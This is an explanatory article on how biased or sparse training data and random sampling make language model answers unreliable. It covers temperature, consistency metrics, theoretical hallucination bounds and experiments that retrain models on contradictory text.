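# Biased training data and non-deterministic generation as causes of unreliable language model answers

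## How a language model turns training text into an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training in conversation. Their answers are fluent and often right, but not fully reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the most common concern about AI in a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic.

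An unreliable model may give the same wrong answer every time, or it may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Roughly speaking, biased training data causes the consistent mistakes and randomness causes the inconsistent ones. The two causes interact, though, because the training text largely determines how much randomness can change an answer.

### From text to probabilities

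A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given some text, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. A procedure called the decoder then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a twenty-token passage could take about 10^94 different forms. Any collection of writing contains only a tiny fraction of these, so most of what a model produces is extrapolation.

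Pretraining, the long first stage of training, fits the model to the distribution of a text corpus. Software runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true next token. Suppose one passage occurs many times in the corpus, followed by the year 1912 60% of the time and by 1913 40% of the time. If q is the model's probability for 1912, the average penalty is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6. So training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text, regardless of whether the year was really 1912. Most passages never recur word for word, so the model has to carry frequencies over from similar passages,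 which makes the calculation much less simple.

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training raises the probability of answers like those that scored well. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. After post-training, the model's probabilities no longer mirror the corpus, so nobody can predict an answer by counting documents alone.

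### Choosing a token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the draw, a setting called temperature, written T, can sharpen or flatten the distribution. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Engineers call this function the softmax. At T = 1 it gives the model's own probabilities.

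Suppose the two years in the earlier example are single tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Setting the temperature to T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 2, taking square roots and rescaling gives 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero, the probabilities approach 1 and 0. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software generally treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily.

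Changing the temperature does not change which year is most probable. With greedy decoding, a model that answered 1912 60% of the time answers 1912 every time, so it is always right if the correct year is 1912 and always wrong if it is 1913.

Top-p sampling instead cuts off the long tail of improbable tokens, any one of which could derail a sentence. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities. Setting p to 0.9 keeps both years, while 0.5 keeps only 1912 and so gives the same outcome as greedy decoding.

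The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a random-looking series of numbers from a starting value called the seed. In the example, a number below 0.6 selects 1912 and a higher one selects 1913. The same seed and the same probabilities give the same answer, and Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model will then match token for token through a whole text. On a shared server, however, rounding differences can shift the probabilities slightly, even at temperature zero.

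Real answers contain many tokens, and each choice changes the probabilities for the next. Two runs can match for a paragraph, differ at one word, and stay different from then on. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent (a model that can act through software tools), where a few tokens determine whether the agent looks up an order or passes the complaint to a human. Reasoning models may sample thousands of tokens before they reach an answer, so the answer can vary even if no single choice was close to 50/50.

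Much of the research on temperature used models whose users could set it, but for some newer models the company chooses the sampling settings. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no option to switch reasoning off. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models.

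### Repeatable and varying errors

Accuracy and consistency are separate properties. If someone puts the same question to a model many times, any one answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Answer stays the same across runs | Answer changes across runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on this run** | Dependable answer | Right this time, but another run may be wrong |
| **Wrong on this run** | Repeatable error | Varying error |

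A repeatable error is a wrong answer that the model gives on all or nearly all runs. A varying error appears on only some runs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a varying error. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different mutant, KRAS G12D.

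Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary mistakes confabulations and distinguish them from consistent mistakes that a model learns from erroneous text, such as common misconceptions. They also list other sources of error, including systematic failures of reasoning and training rewards that favoured a false answer, so a repeatable error does not prove that the data were bad. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeatable errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They suggest that these errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from the supervised stage of training, but they leave the question open and call for controlled experiments.

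Which of the two bottom cells an error falls into depends on the tester's choices. Tan and colleagues take the greedy answer, draw fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5, and count an error as repeatable only if all sixteen mean the same thing. One answer with a different meaning moves the error to the other cell. Changing the temperature can also move it, even though the weakness in the model is the same. By the softmax formula, a wrong one-token answer with a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 would appear in all fifteen samples 46% of the time at that temperature and 96% of the time at T = 0.5.

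Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is also a judgement. The usual test, which Farquhar and colleagues use, groups two answers together if each implies the other. This works well for "Paris" and "It's Paris". But when they asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the test counted these as a disagreement.

A changing answer is not always a sign of error, either. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) give two other explanations in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. The question may be ambiguous, so that the model interprets it in different reasonable ways on different runs, or the model may have no preference among the options but still have to name one. They cite an experiment in which researchers had forced models to choose which nationality's lives to save. When a later team added a neutral option, OpenAI's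 GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The table above therefore works best for questions with one clear reading and one right answer.

### Where the randomness enters, and what the data contributes

Training normally starts from random weights and takes the text in a shuffled order, so two training runs on the same corpus produce somewhat different models. Training happens once, and everyone uses the same weights after release. If randomness in training causes the model to get a fact wrong, it can therefore repeat the error every time it is asked about that fact.

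Sampling, by contrast, happens again for every answer. So does serving, which means running the model for many users at once and is the source of the small rounding differences. A chatbot may also get different search results than it did yesterday, or the company may have updated the model. The question then looks the same to the user, but the model's input or the model itself has changed.

The training text is fixed by the time anybody asks a question. Its gaps, skew and contradictions shape the distribution from which the decoder draws. Where the corpus has almost nothing on a subject, probability may spread over many plausible answers, and sampling will produce a different one each time. Where sources contradict each other in a ratio of 60 to 40, the result is something like the example of the two years. Where a popular misconception outnumbers its correction by twenty to one, the wrong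 answer gets a probability of about 0.95, and sampling rarely produces the correct one. This account is idealised because it leaves out post-training and assumes that the model fits its corpus well. Gaps in particular can instead produce consistent errors, since a model may fill one with the same familiar but wrong name on every run.

Training-data skew means that some facts, phrasings, tasks or groups appear far more often in the training text than others. It differs from what most people mean by a biased AI, which is social bias, where a model systematically treats people differently according to group, dialect or name. A model that makes more mistakes in a rare programming language than in a common one may well suffer from skew, but it doesn't treat any group of people unfairly. A model that suggests a lower salary when only the applicant's name changes shows social bias. Skewed text is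 one possible source of this bias, and the choices people make in post-training are another.

Statisticians also use "bias" in another sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, which persists across runs, plus variance, which changes between them. This is close to the distinction between repeatable and varying error, but treated as a matter of degree. Bias in this sense implies nothing about the training data or how anyone is treated.

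### Measures of consistency

The agreement rate is the share of questions that get the same answer on every one of N runs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) defines one version for the complete text and another for the answer extracted from it, so that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as equal. Neither version depends on whether the answers are correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answers on every run would score 100%.

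Pass@1 is the chance that one try is right, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass^k is the chance that k tries are all right. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024) for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, which suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test on 507 business tasks, the model Kimi-K3 had a pass@20 of 94% and a pass^20 of 18%.

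Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish models that answer consistently across runs from models that don't. For example, two models may both average 80% on a ten-question test. One gets the same eight questions right on every run and gives the same wrong answers to the other two, so its pass^8 is 80% and its agreement rate is 100%. The other has an 80% chance of being right on each question, independently on every run. Its pass^8 is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. Its agreement rate over eight runs is also about 17%, because eight answers will hardly ever agree unless all are right.

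Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of tries. The formula from Yao and colleagues divides the number of ways to pick k tries from the c successful ones by the number of ways to pick k from all n. With 8 successes in 10 tries, the estimate is 28/45, or 62%, for pass^2 and 1/45, or 2.2%, for pass^8. *AgentWorld* (2026) presents that 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 17%, as in the example above. The formula is right on average, but its estimate for a single task varies widely when k is close to n. For pass^8, nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%.

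The estimate also requires that earlier tries do not affect later ones, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. This is easy to arrange for a trivia question. But if an agent cancels a booking on its first try, it faces a different task on its second unless the tester restores the booking in between.

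## What theory says about errors caused by rare and lopsided data

A language model would still get some facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text were true. The proof first appeared in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), and then in the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It concerns plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, in base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. It matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

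Another theory from 2026 deals with a different problem, in which the model has the relevant fact but a much more common association leads it to the wrong answer.

### The "is it valid" problem

Kalai and colleagues' main idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For a birthday question with a fixed date format, E contains the 364 wrong dates, and V contains the right date and "I don't know". Real training text follows a distribution p, which gives no probability to errors. The base model's error rate, err, is the total probability that its own distribution, p̂, gives to E.

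In the "is it valid" problem, a judge has to label texts as valid or as errors. Half of the texts come from p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge if one counts a text as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of texts that it mislabels is err_iiv. The bound is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

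where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts the model accepts. It compares the probability that the model gives to this set with the share of real text that falls in it.

The proof has two parts, one for each kind of mislabelling. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects fall below the threshold, and their share of real text is twice their share of the test. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold is within δ of that share of real text. Valid texts there can have at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together, so the rest of that probability must be on errors.

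### Why δ is small after pretraining

Suppose a model gives the texts in A a total probability of 30%, but only 25% of real text falls in A, so δ is 0.05. Scaling those probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the average penalty in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty changes at a rate of exactly δ as this scaling begins. Because pretraining adjusts the model to lower the penalty, and this adjustment is simple, a well-trained base model should need little more of it.

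This is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right. It doesn't require a good model, since one that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration in free writing.

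### Birthdays that appear once

If a birthday never occurs in the training text, the model cannot judge better than chance whether a given date is correct. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows this by treating the true date as if it were picked at random after training ended, which is possible because training never used it. Suppose the model accepts 73 of the 365 dates. The true date has an 80% chance of being among those it rejects, and on average the model accepts 20% of the wrong dates. True statements and errors each make up half the test, so the model mislabels 50% overall. The result is the same for any other number of accepted dates. The misclassification rate across all questions, err_iiv, is therefore at least half the share of questions about unseen birthdays, and the factor of 2 in the bound raises this to the whole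 share.

Nobody can directly count the facts that a corpus leaves out, but statisticians can estimate the missing mass, which is the chance that the next fact from the same source will be one that the sample does not contain. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of facts that appear exactly once (singletons) divided by the total number of observations. If we remove one observation at random, its fact will be absent from the rest of the sample exactly when it is a singleton, so the share of singletons shows roughly how often a new observation will be a fact not yet in the sample.

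A corpus with 1,000 statements of birthdays might mention 200 people once each and 40 celebrities 20 times each. The singleton rate is then 200/1,000, or 20%, even though 83% of the people are singletons. A base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided that people come up in the questions in the same proportions as in the corpus.

The "about" covers several corrections. In full, the theorem for arbitrary facts is

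err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with at least 99% probability, where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays the second term is only half a percentage point. The third is a margin for chance in the sampling, and it can be large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. For the imaginary corpus of 1,000 statements, the margin exceeds 100% and there is no guarantee at all.

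The estimate also assumes that observations are independent, but in real text they aren't. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* (1996) tested Good–Turing on two- and three-word sequences and suggested that it gives too little probability to unseen ones because language is "clumpy". For example, a date might appear three times in one obituary and nowhere else. If facts clump like this, counting singletons underestimates the missing mass, and the real minimum error rate is higher than the formula gives.

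Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simple models that choose each word based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%, half the increase that the singleton term alone would suggest. Miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it, so the result is compatible with the theorem.

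### How a gap becomes a varying error

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The supplement describes an ideal model that would behave in much the same way. It memorises every birthday in its training text and says "I don't know" as often as the text does. When it gives a date for someone it has not seen, it chooses among all 365 with equal probability. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost the same as the singleton rate, so the lower bound on errors cannot be much higher. Three dates sampled from it for the same unseen person would all be different 99% of the time.

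A calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates for each unseen person. A model that put 90% of its probability on a single date for each person would be right only about once in 365 times, so it would be badly calibrated. Greedy decoding would also pick one date per person, without improving accuracy.

The DeepSeek answers fit this account but don't prove it. DeepSeek-V3 had gone through post-training, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, and three answers give little information about the shape of a distribution. Errors that vary between attempts also have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered either two or three in each of ten attempts. The question involves no rare fact, but a model processes the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model,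 got the answer right by spelling the word out first.

### When a common association overrides the question

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such mistakes come from frequencies in the training text, which links short distances with walking far more often than it links car washes with the need to drive.

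They describe answering as two hidden steps. A prompt z brings up a key k, which is a salient feature such as "50 metres" or "car wash". The key then brings up a task t, such as choosing how to travel a short distance. The probability of an answer y adds up the contributions of all the pairs:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

Each pair also has a prior weight π(k, t), which is the frequency of the key in the corpus multiplied by how often the task occurs with that key. Let y* be the correct answer, which comes from the pair (k*, t*), and let yₛ be the shortcut answer, which comes from (kₛ, tₛ). Their first theorem is approximately

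P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] · [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

They assume that the second bracket is at least 1, which means that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct route leads to the correct answer. If the shortcut pair is also more frequent in the corpus, the wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.

The proof also needs the much stronger assumption that the wording of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two pairs. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a prompt that cannot shift the weights cannot overcome a prior. Hu and colleagues make this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable. They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide each weight by up to a factor B. The shortcut then dominates if its prior weight is more than B² times that of the correct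 pair. If B is 3, the common association has to be more than nine times as frequent as the correct one to meet this condition. They do not estimate B for an actual model.

Hu and colleagues' main experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds one fact that rules one of them out. One description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it adds that the physicist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The experiment tested four models without web search, each with two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low rate is hard to interpret. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no error rate was above 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no mistakes.

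Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning chose the wrong scientist, it had answered both separate questions correctly 61% of the time. Across the eight configurations, this figure ranged from 36% to 80%. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain all the errors, although the figures probably overstate what the models knew, since random guessing gets two yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time.

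The evidence that frequency causes the errors is weaker. All eight configurations made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for the more familiar name should produce more. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university, rather than fame in general. They may be right, but they could not count how often such links occur because they had no access to the training corpora.

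A second experiment used 500 everyday choices. In one, a mechanic needs to read the serial plate on a mower and can either drive the mower to the repair bay or walk there without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36% for DeepSeek. The misleading associations came from a database of words that people associate with each other, and they may not match the associations' frequencies in a training corpus.

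### Flat and sharp distributions

The two theories predict different errors when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. A gap in the training data flattens the distribution over possible answers, so the errors vary. Skewed data concentrates the distribution on one answer, which makes the error repeatable if the shortcut is strong enough. Asking again may therefore expose an invented birthday, but it often won't expose an error caused by a shortcut.

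Hu and colleagues' error rates are based on one answer per question, so they don't directly show which mistakes would recur. A side experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, gives some indication. It used semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much an answer's meaning varies between samples. The method scored 0.53 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the wrong answers varied little more than the right ones. All eight configurations of the larger models also got the same ten questions wrong, which is far more shared errors than we would expect if their errors were independent. A shared association or a mistake in the answer key could explain this.

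The contrast is less clear if the model has too little memory for its facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that must distinguish a limited set of true statements from a vast number of plausible false ones. Its training data is perfect, and it may reject anything it has not seen. They calculate that a model that accepts every true statement and 1% of the false ones needs at least about 6.6 bits of memory per fact. Each further tenfold reduction in false acceptances requires another 3.3 bits per fact.

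Guo and Li prove that, under the usual logarithmic penalty, the best strategy for a model with too little memory is to stay confident about all the true statements and be equally confident about some false ones, rather than forget some facts or become less confident about all of them. They found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers. If a model stored birthdays this way and accepted 1% of wrong dates, it would be as confident in three or four wrong dates for each person as in the right one. Because these errors come from what the model has stored, the same wrong dates would probably recur. Rare facts can therefore produce confident errors as well as scattered guesses.

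### From a base model to a chatbot

Kalai and Vempala write that their result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", though the title sounds as if it applies to all language models. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, answers what these cover, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, because people rarely write "I don't know" that often.

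A model can therefore avoid these errors by abstaining, although most benchmarks give no credit for it. Abstaining can also mean withholding correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a simulation of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding its less confident answers also means withholding 52% of its correct ones. Even perfect calibration does not ensure that confidence can be used to decide which answers to withhold. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 75%, and is right 75% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

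Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent falsehoods, either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model with an innovation rate above zero will almost certainly produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot eliminate them while the model keeps making new statements. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and correctly add two numbers it has never seen together.

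None of these bounds gives the actual error rate of a deployed chatbot. Post-training can make δ large enough that the lower bound falls to zero or below. The public doesn't ask about people in proportion to how often a corpus mentions them, and outsiders usually cannot count the singletons in a company's training data. The chatbot may also search the web for a birthday it has not learned. Even if all these numbers were known, the bound would limit only the average over many questions and would not identify which answers were wrong.

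A low bound does not guarantee accuracy either. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in catalogues, CVs and references, but models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues accept that their bound does not explain this, and suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

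## Experiments that train models on skewed or contradictory text

To show that training text causes an error, researchers have to change the text, retrain the model and check whether the error changes. Comparing a finished model's mistakes with the number of training documents that mention each fact shows only a correlation, because obscure facts differ from famous ones in more ways than frequency. Retraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models, invented facts or brief training. Few of the models had any post-training.

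### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

If half of a corpus gives the right answer and half gives a wrong one, a model that only copies frequencies will give the two answers equal probability. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models give the correct answer a higher probability than that. The main experiment trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, as if 1 were always added to a product.

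Krestnikov scored the models by the aggregate share:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written for the problem, which was 12 on average for random errors. A model that copies frequencies gives half of its probability to the correct solution, whether the other half all goes to the wrong solution in the corpus or spreads over the possible ones. A share above 50% therefore means that the correct solution has an advantage beyond its frequency.

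Many studies instead compare the correct solution with a single wrong one and count how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. A model that copies frequencies but has not memorised which random error goes with which problem would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of the 12 possible errors about 4%. The correct solution would then score higher in every comparison, even though the model has no tendency towards the truth.

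| Model size (parameters) | Aggregate share, random errors | Pairwise score, random errors | Aggregate share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights), the pairwise score is 37 points above chance, but the aggregate share is only 9 points above. In the smaller models, the pairwise score suggests a strong preference for the truth where the aggregate share shows none. Their low shares don't mean that they favour errors, because very small models put a lot of probability on solutions they have never seen. Even when Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related corpus with no errors, the correct solution's share was only 64%. On a second corpus, with fewer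 possible errors per problem, the correct solution's advantage appeared from 12 million parameters upwards and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

The correct solution had no advantage against one false rule at any model size. Its shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The one exception was a separate experiment in which a false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution. The correct version had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

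When the errors were consistent, their frequency strongly affected which solutions the models favoured. The models favoured the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions used it, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise score is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's share was 36%, compared with the 20% expected if the models had copied the frequencies in the training text.

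These results also help explain which errors vary between runs. If the correct answer has a probability of 50% and 12 wrong answers have about 4% each, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a wrong answer half the time, but greedy decoding will usually find the correct one. If a single wrong answer has the other 50%, a tiny difference in probability determines which answer greedy decoding returns every time. When Krestnikov used greedy decoding with the 86-million-parameter models, those trained on random errors solved 53% of the test problems, and those trained on the false rule solved 36%. None of them could do the multi-step arithmetic, which shows the limits of models this size.

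### Errors that a model can predict

Models favor the truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule. Krestnikov first attributed this difference to the complexity of the false rule, since a model needs more memory to store a complicated one, but later withdrew the claim. Two experiments had seemed to support it, but only when scored by comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one. In one of them, adding a second false rule raised this pairwise score from 47% to 79%, while the aggregate share stayed at 48%.

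A later experiment varied how easily a model could predict the error. The wrong answers came from a list of about 17 possibilities for each problem. In one corpus, the program picked from this list at random. In another, it added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. A model can learn that pattern and predict the wrong answer.

Krestnikov ran this comparison at five model sizes, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using problems the models had not seen. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random selection and 43.1% to 44.7% with the learnable pattern. It was 47.6% to 49.2% when the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

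The pattern may have lowered the models' confidence in the correct answer without making them adopt the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The rest of the probability on false answers was spread over others from the list. Krestnikov did not save the data needed to tell whether the models had adopted the false system or only lost confidence in the correct answer.

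A popular misconception resembles the consistent rule more than random errors, because many people repeat it in the same form. Krestnikov roughly tested this on ordinary text by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. They again assigned a consistent falsehood at least as much probability as the truth, but they were small, with at most 86 million parameters.

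### Two biographies of the same person

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, expect a model trained on conflicting answers to give one of them at random or the most common one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside models to see how this happens. They call the problem intra-memory knowledge conflict because both versions are stored in the model's weights rather than in the prompt.

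Pham and colleagues wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had two biographies, which were identical except for the person's university or employer. The researchers continued training four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the whole set. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on a set with only one biography per person.

When asked for the disputed fact, the four models each gave the second version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people. An even split would be expected, since the two versions were equally common. With greedy decoding, which the researchers used, contradictory text can produce an answer that looks settled but is right only by chance.

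A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can convert its state after each layer into a provisional next-token distribution. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the model trained on conflicting biographies and its twin became more certain at the same rate until layer 40. The twin then became almost completely certain, while the first model became less certain as the second candidate gained probability. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

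Pham and colleagues traced the choice to attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads pushed the model towards one university and some towards the other. The researchers took the 30 heads that most favoured the losing version and multiplied their signals by five. This changed the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, so the heads help cause the choice.

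The researchers found no set of attention heads that resolves conflicts in general. They propose that each conflicting version has its own pathway through the model, and that the prompt activates one more strongly than the other. If this is right, rewording the prompt could change the answer even with greedy decoding. Their account is incomplete because they did not examine the feed-forward network in each layer, where earlier research had found that much of factual recall takes place.

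The same intervention worked less well on facts about real people and events, changing between 48% and 78% of the answers. The researchers had added false versions of these facts to the training text, but real names also appear in many documents from the original training, which the researchers couldn't control. Experiments with invented biographies probably make conflicts look simpler than they are in an ordinary model.

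The style of a source can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model rates as more likely. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained the model LLaMA-2-7B on two conflicting versions of the lives of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's facts a higher probability 64% of the time. The figure was 61% for newspapers over social media, and about 60% for correct spelling over poor spelling. Newspapers and scientific reports were almost exactly even.

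Li and colleagues suggest that models pick up signs of which texts tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional texts mostly supported the first group's claims. The model also favoured that group's claims about people who had no additional texts. Similar cues may help a model learn from reliable sources, but they would equally favour a falsehood written in formal prose and copied across many sites.

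### Editing the original training text

Experiments with invented people make it easy to control what a model has read, but they don't show how much real documents matter. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited the actual pretraining text of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published the training data and intermediate versions. They found facts that the model learned between two saved versions, identified the documents from that stretch of training that seemed relevant, replaced them, and repeated the stretch from the earlier version. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the remaining text.

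For simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", the first test replaced documents that mentioned both names, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the total. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name completely stopped the model from learning the chosen facts, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

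The reverse experiment moved documents to an earlier point in training, and the model then learned many of the facts earlier, though not all of them. Documents that mention both names therefore help a model learn a fact, but they cannot be the only source. The model may also have learned from earlier text, or combined information from several documents.

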